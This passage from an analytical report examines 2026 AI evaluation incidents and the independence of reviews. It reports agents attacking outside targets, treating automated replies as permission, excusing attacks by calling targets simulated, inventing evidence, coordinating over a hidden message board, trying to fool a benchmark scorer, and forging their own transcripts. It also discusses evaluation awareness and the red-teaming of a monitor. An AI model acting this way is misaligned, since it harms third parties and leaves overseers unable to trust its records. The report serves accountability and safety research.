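The researchers also edited the evidence just before the model committed to the upload. Stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. This matches AISI's result. However, when one line stated flatly that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded by that route, though in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do it.

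A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the model's context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Once the model has started on a course of action, it seems more likely to continue. AISI's reconstruction may have had the same effect, because it began in the middle of an attack.

In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that claim and said it had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs. The correction is credible because the earlier explanation was more favourable to the company. It also shows the risk of acting on the first account of an incident.

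AISI and Anthropic disagree somewhat about the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they concede that their evidence is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic, which does know, found biased reasoning in its training records, but the rate did not rise during training, and the company could not identify a single root cause. Outsiders can't check these findings, and a developer has an interest in not finding fault with its own training.

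### GPT-6 Astra and the hundred scenarios

AISI also tested whether models would start such an attack without inheriting one. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had a model write 100 scenarios based on recent incidents. Each gave the agent a difficult hacking challenge with a defined target, internet access that seemed to be on by accident and, usually, a summary of earlier failed attempts. Other language models simulated every website and person the agent dealt with. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with the developers' cyber classifiers off.

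AISI recorded how far each run went, from researching an outsider to writing an attack, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and trying to deliver malicious code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

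With about 500 runs per model, the exact 95% intervals are roughly 25–33% for Astra and 4–9% for Sol. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the five runs of each scenario are likely to resemble one another. At the extreme, if all five always ended the same way, AISI would in effect have only 100 observations per model, and the intervals would widen to about 20–39% and 2–13%. They still wouldn't overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

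In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results from the same evaluation for eight models. The intervals below treat the runs as independent.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 56–64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 27–38% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 5–13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 5–10% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 0.3–2.3% |
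| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 0–1.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | 0–1.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | 0–0.7% |

The low rates are less reassuring than they look. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, rather than harm or scope, as its reason for stopping, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. It also often continued the attack it inherited in AISI's reconstruction of the July incident. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its measured rate could be too low.

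The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of its PyPI incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. In AISI's test, the rates for those two later models were 1% and 0.3%. Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than the other two in both tests, and that ranking is much more reliable than any single percentage.

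Even the ranking of Astra and Sol depends on what the test covers. OpenAI reported that, in its own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. This finding and AISI's can both be true, because OpenAI was describing restrictions in general, while AISI tested one kind of attack in scenarios it wrote to elicit that attack. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

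Astra completed far fewer attacks when its instructions were clearer. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave in early testing and added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (37–66%) to 4 of 49 (2–20%). This is also relevant to the July incident, because AISI had not set explicit limits on its agents' internet use. Unclear instructions probably explain much of the behaviour, but not the four runs in which Astra attacked despite the added sentence.

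In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra always got the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A human contractor who asked to attack an outside system and got that answer might also claim to have permission, but Astra sometimes noted in its reasoning that the message was automated and went ahead anyway.

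### Whether misconduct in a simulation counts

Astra was tested in a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the replies to its commands were fabricated. On one view, AISI therefore measured how Astra behaves when it believes a situation is fictional. A model that attacks a maintainer it correctly takes to be fictional has harmed nobody, and it might behave differently towards a real person.

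The evaluator observes only the overall attack rate, *bs* + (1 − *b*)*r*, where *b* is the share of runs in which the model believes its world is a simulation, *s* is its attack rate in those runs and *r* is its attack rate in the rest. If *b* is 89%, Astra's overall rate of 32% is consistent with a model that attacks about 32% of the time whatever it believes, and equally with one that attacks 35% of the time when it believes its targets are fictional and 5% when it believes they are real. If the same situations arose in the real world and the model nearly always recognised them as real, the first model would still attack in about 32% of them and the second in about 5%.

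The published figures are not enough to tell which of these is closer to the truth. Astra attacked in 32% of runs and called the replies fabricated in 89%, so it must have done both in at least 21% of runs. That is about two-thirds of the runs in which it attacked, and it could be all of them. AISI left Astra out of its main analysis of the July incident because Astra's simulation awareness was too high for the researchers to trust the results.

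AISI nevertheless recommends that evaluators count misconduct in simulations as important evidence, even when the model has said that it is in a test. Its best argument comes from the July incident, in which Mythos 5 also said that its targets were simulated, but they were real people. A model that can mistake a real situation for a simulation may act there as it does in simulations. OpenAI has reported that models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, even though that traffic was real work.

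It also matters why a model believes its targets are fictional. If it calls them fictional because that suits its task, the statement is an excuse and does little to explain the attack. Mythos 5 made invalid arguments and persisted when AISI gave it better information, which supports this reading. Astra sometimes invented evidence, as when it claimed that a file's 64-character fingerprint had only 63 characters and was therefore fake. AISI also argues that Astra broke the limits of its task whether or not its world was real, so the attacks were at least a failure to follow instructions.

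Some evidence points the other way. Some of the errors Astra found in the simulation were real, including a bug in a fake CAPTCHA. A model's belief about whether its environment is real can also affect what it does. In Anthropic's experiment, a flat statement that the host was live stopped Mythos 5's upload. Another internal model abandoned its attack every time Anthropic's researchers inserted a statement that the environment was real into its reasoning. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying those results to the real world.

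Simulations can also make a model look better behaved than it is. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave well for that reason, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models did so far more often and attacked far less, so AISI could not tell whether they were better behaved or better at recognising tests.

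A model's written reasoning may not reveal all of its awareness of being tested. When AISI's researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the evaluation, it identified the evaluation at least partly as a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test.

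AISI's argument about Mythos 5 is stronger than the opposing one. Mythos 5 attacked real people in July, carried on in simulation when it had strong evidence that its target was real, and rarely said that the replies to its commands were fabricated. The case against Astra is weaker. AISI has shown that Astra will attack outsiders in a simulation that it often recognises as one, sometimes after describing the target as probably real. But AISI has not yet measured how much Astra's behaviour depends on that recognition. It could do this by making the simulation more convincing in steps and checking whether the attack rate falls.

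The results are also more relevant to some settings than others. An agent in a genuine cyber exercise has good reason to think its targets are fictional, so if someone connects it to the internet by mistake, its situation closely resembles AISI's simulation. The situation of an agent that handles a company's invoices is very different from the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues say their results come from cybersecurity challenges and provide no evidence about how far they apply elsewhere. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

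### What the percentage can support

The 29.2% figure is AISI's estimate of how often Astra attacks in simulated scenarios, not the chance that it will attack someone in real use. That chance also depends on how often an agent ends up in a situation like those scenarios and how often the safeguards fail to stop an attack. The scenarios were not a random sample of what customers do, and AISI thought that OpenAI's classifiers, which were off during the tests, would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

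The finding would still support requiring testers to isolate agents from the internet whenever classifiers are off, because AISI's scenarios closely match that situation. It would also support a demand that OpenAI show how often its classifiers stop such attacks. It would be a poor basis for banning a product that has the classifiers on. A rate of zero would also be a poor basis for exempting a model, since Opus 5.5's result could occur with a true rate of about 1% even if the model didn't recognise the test.

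If a software company claimed in court that an agent running on Astra had tampered with its code, the 29.2% would not show that Astra did it. The company would need logs, account records or the agent's transcript, and if those showed an attack, it wouldn't matter that most of AISI's runs ended without one. The percentage would be more useful for deciding whether the developer could have foreseen the harm, since after 28 September 2026 OpenAI could hardly say that nobody had warned it that Astra might attack open-source projects.

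The defence would have a reasonable reply if the customer had switched off safeguards or given the agent vague instructions. The court would then need to ask which of AISI's conditions most resembled the customer's set-up. In the ten scenarios where Astra misbehaved most, its rate of misbehaviour was 52% or 8% depending on one sentence about scope, and neither figure applies to an agent with its classifiers on.

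## Independent review of incidents

AISI ran the test that went wrong in July 2026, wrote the account of it and announced its own fixes. In August, AISI said it also intended to work with METR on "an independent third-party review", whose scope the two were still settling. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR is an American non-profit founded in 2022 by Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

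No review appears to have come out by December 2026. On 25 November, AISI's blog index listed neither a review by METR nor a statement of its scope. It isn't clear whether the two organisations agreed a scope, whether METR has started or the plan has lapsed, who would pay, or whether METR could publish without AISI's consent. AISI resumed most of its evaluations on 1 October, when no outside findings were public. In its follow-up of 23 October, AISI (2026) pointed to a separate analysis by Anthropic, but that analysis isn't an independent review because Anthropic built the model that attacked the maintainer.

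If the review does appear, its value to outsiders will depend mostly on who chose the reviewer, who paid, what the reviewer could see, who could remove material from the report and who published it. METR has worked under two quite different sets of terms at OpenAI.

### Two reviews at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's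 automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They agreed the terms of their investigation with OpenAI on 29 July and published their report on 26 August.

The two non-profits already had one employee each at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, these employees tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a post of 22 October, describes this pilot. The pilot tested safeguards and did not investigate an incident, but it shows how much the terms can vary when the same organisations deal with the same company in the same weeks.

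| | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers | OpenAI, by agreement with METR and Redwood | OpenAI, by agreement with METR and Redwood |
| Who paid | OpenAI paid no fee but gave about $400,000 of free computing credits | Not reported; METR's standard policy is to take no payment |
| Access | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, conversations with nine researchers | Three weeks, internal code and documents, interviews with about a dozen staff |
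| Who could redact | OpenAI, but the reviewers could state whether important redactions remained unexplained | OpenAI, and the reviewers could not disclose redactions on their own |
| Who published | METR and Redwood published a long report | METR and Redwood published a short summary; OpenAI received the 61-page report |

The pilot gave the reviewers deeper access but left them less free to speak. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI staff accompanied the reviewers on site, where they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Confidentiality is easier to justify here because a full account of a monitoring system's weaknesses could help an agent evade it. Still, the public has to rely on a summary without seeing the evidence behind it.

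In both cases OpenAI could decide whether a review took place. It also set the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal inquiry and its planned repairs.

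Of the seven questions the reviewers answered, OpenAI added the one about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. A company under review has an obvious interest in asking this, but the answer was useful. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, and most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks. AISI's faulty prompts had also led some agents to believe their task had no legitimate solution.

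Just before the agreement, METR had set out what it thinks such an inquiry needs. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough inquiry, it suggested removing parts of that data and retraining to see whether the behaviour changes. The OpenAI inquiry's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of why OpenAI's models were inclined to do it.

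The reviewers used the free credits to analyse the evidence, so these were not a fee. But they depended on OpenAI for their main tool. Over the three visits, the company raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and without the increase they would have analysed far less of the material.

### What a redaction statement tells a reader

At the start of the August report, the reviewers wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but the reviewers saw the removed material and risked their reputations by making the statement. An earlier report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, included a similar statement about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

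The statement covers only the reviewers' conclusions, so a redaction can still matter to someone with a different question. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model in the attack, citing intellectual property, and the reviewers marked the redaction. They did not need that passage to describe the attack, but a regulator would need it to judge whether the model's training was at fault. OpenAI also limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. The reviewers paraphrased other quotations and marked the paraphrases.

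In the pilot, the reviewers gave up the right to speak independently about what the summary left out. If OpenAI had cut a damaging paragraph, they could not have told the public without its consent. Readers therefore can't tell whether a summary is short for good reasons or because something important was removed. There is no evidence that OpenAI abused this power, and METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

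Pressure can also affect a review in ways other than redaction. The August reviewers made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues stood by their substantive claims, but disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected how they drafted the review and negotiated redactions. Few reviewers would admit to such a worry, and the admission is a good reason to trust their facts. It is also a reason to suspect that their wording is milder than it would have been if they had never needed another invitation.

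OpenAI's own report on the incident drew in part on the reviewers' work. OpenAI said it had confirmed its understanding with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check it, so their findings are not an endorsement of it.

The terms under which METR publishes vary between evaluations, so readers can't infer them from its name alone. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

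### Reading transcripts at scale

The Hugging Face investigators had 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used for their analysis, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. An unreleased OpenAI model powered the rest. The investigators saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol misleading them, but they could not rule it out. They did find mistakes. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third wrote about an attacking agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, but did not make clear that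 this was deceptive. The investigators thought a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

The investigators counted more than 70,000 messages from the files on the board. They relied on AI to sort the messages by purpose and to pick out revealing episodes, so those results deserve less confidence than the count.

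The transcripts were not fully reliable either. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the answer, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Some succeeded on a small scale by making the record show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one such substitution. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not have detected a perfect forgery. The investigators argued that if agents had managed one, some half-successful attempts would probably have turned up too. This inference is sensible but doesn't rule out a perfect forgery.

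The message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights over the computers that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, having seen only failed attempts to delete messages.

To check whether they had the right transcripts, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 barely supports that claim, because even if they had traced every message, the lower bound of the exact 95% confidence interval would be about 96%.

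The length of the visits mattered too. OpenAI and the reviewers had planned a single two-day visit, during which the reviewers worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and, on the last visit, gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", a word used throughout the message board, was the name of an agent, not a project stage. That agent had organised much of the cheating. A report written after two days would probably have misunderstood how the agents co-operated, and readers could not have told this from its text.

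AISI's incident would be much easier to review, because a small team could read the transcripts of the 10 affected runs by hand. Getting access to the models' full reasoning would be harder. If Anthropic holds that text, METR would need co-operation from both Anthropic and AISI.

A planned review can help uncover incidents even before the reviewer has read anything. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents. While collecting transcripts to share with METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, which contained the fourth of these incidents, from January 2026. Anthropic might have found it anyway, but having to share the transcripts gave it a reason to look again.

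### Reviewers with other interests

Developers have begun to invite outside experts to work inside their companies for weeks or months. These embedded evaluators can study how a developer trains and uses its models, instead of testing only the finished product. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's.

Anthropic's first choice, the consulting company Accenture, was controversial. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not do other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

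The letter identifies the more serious of the two problems, which is the joint business. Companies routinely pay their financial auditors, and an evaluator that takes a fee can still judge independently if its contract gives it the freedom to do so. But a harsh finding that damaged the joint business could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee. For much the same reason, American law has since 2002 restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

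Anthropic's choice has some merit, because Accenture can supply more staff than a non-profit can, and Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers. Anthropic concedes that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits in which the non-profits would use their own money. Until those pilots begin, anyone relying on Accenture's findings should give the favourable ones less weight than the unfavourable ones.

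OpenAI instead signed agreements with four specialists on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work in public.

These terms are better than those of the summer pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rules are stricter for what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. An employee's account of a mistake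 might therefore never reach the public, but Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. OpenAI gives the assessors what it thinks each evaluation needs, while an employee can usually look around and follow a lead. He also thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour.

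If METR reviewed AISI, it could have a conflict of interest even though AISI is neither its customer nor its rival. The field is small, and AISI funds some of the research in it. By February 2026, AISI's Alignment Project, which is backed by several partners, had funded 60 outside projects. A reviewer that held such a grant, or hoped for one, would have a reason to be lenient. Disclosing any grants, joint projects or staff exchanges between METR and AISI before the review starts would let readers judge this for themselves.

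METR and AISI also do similar work. AISI defended its open internet access and disabled filters as common practice among evaluators, so another evaluator reviewing those choices would be judging the habits of its own profession. It would understand the technical reasons for them better than most outsiders, but might also excuse them more readily. METR has had to examine its own record too. METR (2026) said on 31 August that a first scan had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its evaluations. In the same post it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and had probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but AISI would still have to consider these incidents before giving METR transcripts that contain attack code and details of the people the agents targeted.

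### The example of air accident investigation

Aviation has had international rules for independent accident investigation for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets them in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The country where an accident happens must investigate it, and the investigators must be able to work independently. Their purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, so many countries limit the use of their reports in court.

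In aviation, the accident investigator is separate from both the airline and the regulator, because either may have contributed to the accident. A regulator might have approved a faulty design or missed poor maintenance. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board began inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, and Congress made it fully independent in 1974. In Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, but the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, is a separate body. The British arrangement shows that an investigator can be part of government and still be separate from the bodies it examines.

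If the July incident is compared to an air accident, AISI's role was closest to the airline's because it operated the test, and Anthropic's was closest to the manufacturer's. Britain has no AI equivalent of the Civil Aviation Authority. An independent investigator would need to be separate from AISI and Anthropic, and preferably from the government department that oversees AISI. METR formally meets this requirement, but it would be investigating at AISI's invitation, while air accident investigators don't need an invitation from the airline.

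Some features of the aviation model need legal powers. Accident investigators can enter a site, seize evidence and question witnesses, and the organisation under investigation can't choose which dates they examine. METR and Redwood had no such powers at OpenAI, where they asked for datasets and received them. They could not run the main model from the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it kept them from testing a central piece of evidence.

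Other features of air accident investigations would work under a voluntary contract. The American board lets manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but keeps them out of the analysis. AISI and Anthropic could explain their systems to a reviewer on the same basis. Under Annex 13, countries involved in an investigation can comment on the draft report and have any rejected comments attached to the final version. Attaching objections would be better than the negotiated edits at OpenAI, because readers would see both the finding and the objection.

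Evaluators could also log every command on a separate system that the agent can't reach, much as a flight recorder keeps a record that an aircraft's crew can't easily rewrite. Agents at OpenAI managed to falsify small parts of their own records, and a separate log would have made the substituted commands easy to detect. It would give an investigator a reliable record of what an agent did, though it wouldn't settle what the agent believed.

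Speed is a harder problem. Under Annex 13, investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. An airliner model may stay in service for decades, so a finding that takes a year can still prevent later accidents. AI models are replaced much faster. Anthropic had released several successors to Mythos 5 by the time AISI published its October analysis. A year-long inquiry would reveal little about the models then on sale, but its findings on how AISI approved and supervised the test would still be useful.

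## What is published and what is withheld

A government evaluator can test a model and report privately to the developer and to ministers without the public learning that the test took place. When METR and Redwood reported on OpenAI's agents, readers at least knew there had been a review. Even if every report a government evaluator publishes is accurate, together they may give a misleading picture of AI models in general, because somebody chose which ones to release. To correct for that choice, readers need to know how the evaluator or its government decides what to publish.

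### How selective publication distorts the record

In an invented example, an evaluator tests 100 models, half of which have a serious fault, and every test gives the right answer. The evaluator publishes 90% of its clean results and 30% of its bad ones, perhaps because developers object to bad results more often or security officials classify more of them.

| | Faulty models | Clean models | Share faulty |
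|---|---|---|---|
| All tested models | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Published results | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| Unpublished results | 35 | 5 | 87.5% |

Someone who reads all 60 published reports will conclude that a quarter of models are faulty, but the true share is half. A tested model with no published report has a 35 in 40 (87.5%) chance of being faulty.

If a share *f* of models are faulty and the evaluator publishes a share *b* of bad results and *c* of clean ones, a model whose result is unpublished is faulty with probability *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)]. When *b* equals *c*, this probability is *f*, so the lack of a published result gives no information about whether the model is faulty. An evaluator can therefore withhold many results without misleading anyone, as long as its reasons for withholding them are unrelated to what they show.

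A reader who knows the two publication rates can correct for selective publication. The published record has one faulty model for every three clean ones, but the evaluator was three times as likely to publish a clean result, so half the models it tested were faulty. Without the rates, the same record could also have come from an evaluator that publishes good and bad results equally often and finds faults in only 25% of models. The chance that an unpublished model is faulty would then be 25%, not 87.5%, and a reader could not tell from the published reports which figure was right.

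The distortion can also run the other way. A government that wanted to warn buyers off a rival country's models might publish 90% of the bad results and 30% of the clean ones. If half of those models were faulty, 75% of the published results would be bad, compared with only 12.5% of the unpublished ones.

All these figures hold only if the reader knows which models the evaluator tested. If the evaluator had picked its 100 models at random from 200 similar ones, 140 models would have no published report, and 85 of those (about 61%) would be faulty. Outsiders therefore need a list of the tests as well as the rule for releasing results.

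### The May agreements and Executive Order 14409

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new testing agreements with three developers (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models not yet released. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five major American developers were now taking part.

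The figure of 40 gives a rough idea of how much CAISI had not published. The reports it had released by then included tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run jointly with AISI, and evaluations of several Chinese models. Most of its results were probably unpublished even before anyone told it to stop publishing.

The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had ordered the announcement removed from the Commerce Department's website while they completed an executive order. Hindustan Times reprinted the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A press-release service still hosts what appears to be a copy of the announcement.

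President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models cross it. The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for telling the public.

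The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get it early. In return, the government would accept nondisclosure and intellectual-property requirements. Trump expressly ruled out a compulsory licensing system. The order leaves NIST, CAISI's parent, with a consulting role and does not mention CAISI.

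The phrase "as appropriate" doesn't help outsiders interpret a lack of published results. An agency could take it to mean withholding only attack instructions, or withholding anything that embarrasses an American company. The order's classified process covers only hacking, so it doesn't explain why CAISI would stop publishing results about mathematics, cost or political bias, which had made up much of its reports on Chinese models.

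### The halt in publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, again citing unnamed people, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The same people said that CAISI was still testing models for the government, and that some officials saw the instruction as part of a struggle over who would control evaluation. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that the whole administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross. She neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in the remarks the newspaper printed.

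Members of Congress from both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that the leading models raised security risks, but he argued that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He also took the order to mean that the NSA director decides when to share assessments. The text lets the director decide which models are covered but leaves sharing to the agencies jointly, so even a senator could be unsure who controls release.

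The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July despite the halt. Either the instruction had exceptions or someone approved those two reports, and no public document explains which.

Khanna, a Democrat, asked Lutnick in his letter of 13 August for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports and removing the page about the agreements, and requested an answer by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also quoted Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025, which directs CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of how far Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points.

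That instruction is the closest thing CAISI has had to a public release rule, and NIST cited it as the reason for the 2025 report on DeepSeek. It applies only to Chinese models, and no equivalent instruction covers American ones.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, would report to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. An unnamed White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. If so, the two men had a say in running CAISI before the order, the halt and both letters.

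On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported as fact that the centre had stopped publishing research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

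Two days later New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched what her office described as the first state-run AI testing programme, based at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists will contribute, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* pointed out that they can study only what companies make public. The programme could repeat CAISSI's tests of released models, but it can't replace the findings about unreleased ones.

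### The unpublished White House framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework at the start of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said the White House would show the details only to participating companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, based on people briefed at White House meetings, that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

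If the sources are right, the government is keeping secret its reviews of the models that outsiders are least able to test. Before a closed model is released, a government evaluator may be the only body besides the developer that has seen how it performs with its safeguards off.

Semafor, also citing unnamed people, reported in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. The same officials reportedly planned a public event to promote the framework. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) found that the White House had still not released the framework.

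Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sought the records from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the American law that lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records' value was "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the secret process.

The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 30 October on behalf of the four agencies and withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The fullest account, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), comes from Bot Mutiny, a small site that covers AI incidents and lawsuits. It describes the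 government's Vaughn index, a list of each withheld record and the reason for withholding it.

| Withheld record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds claimed |
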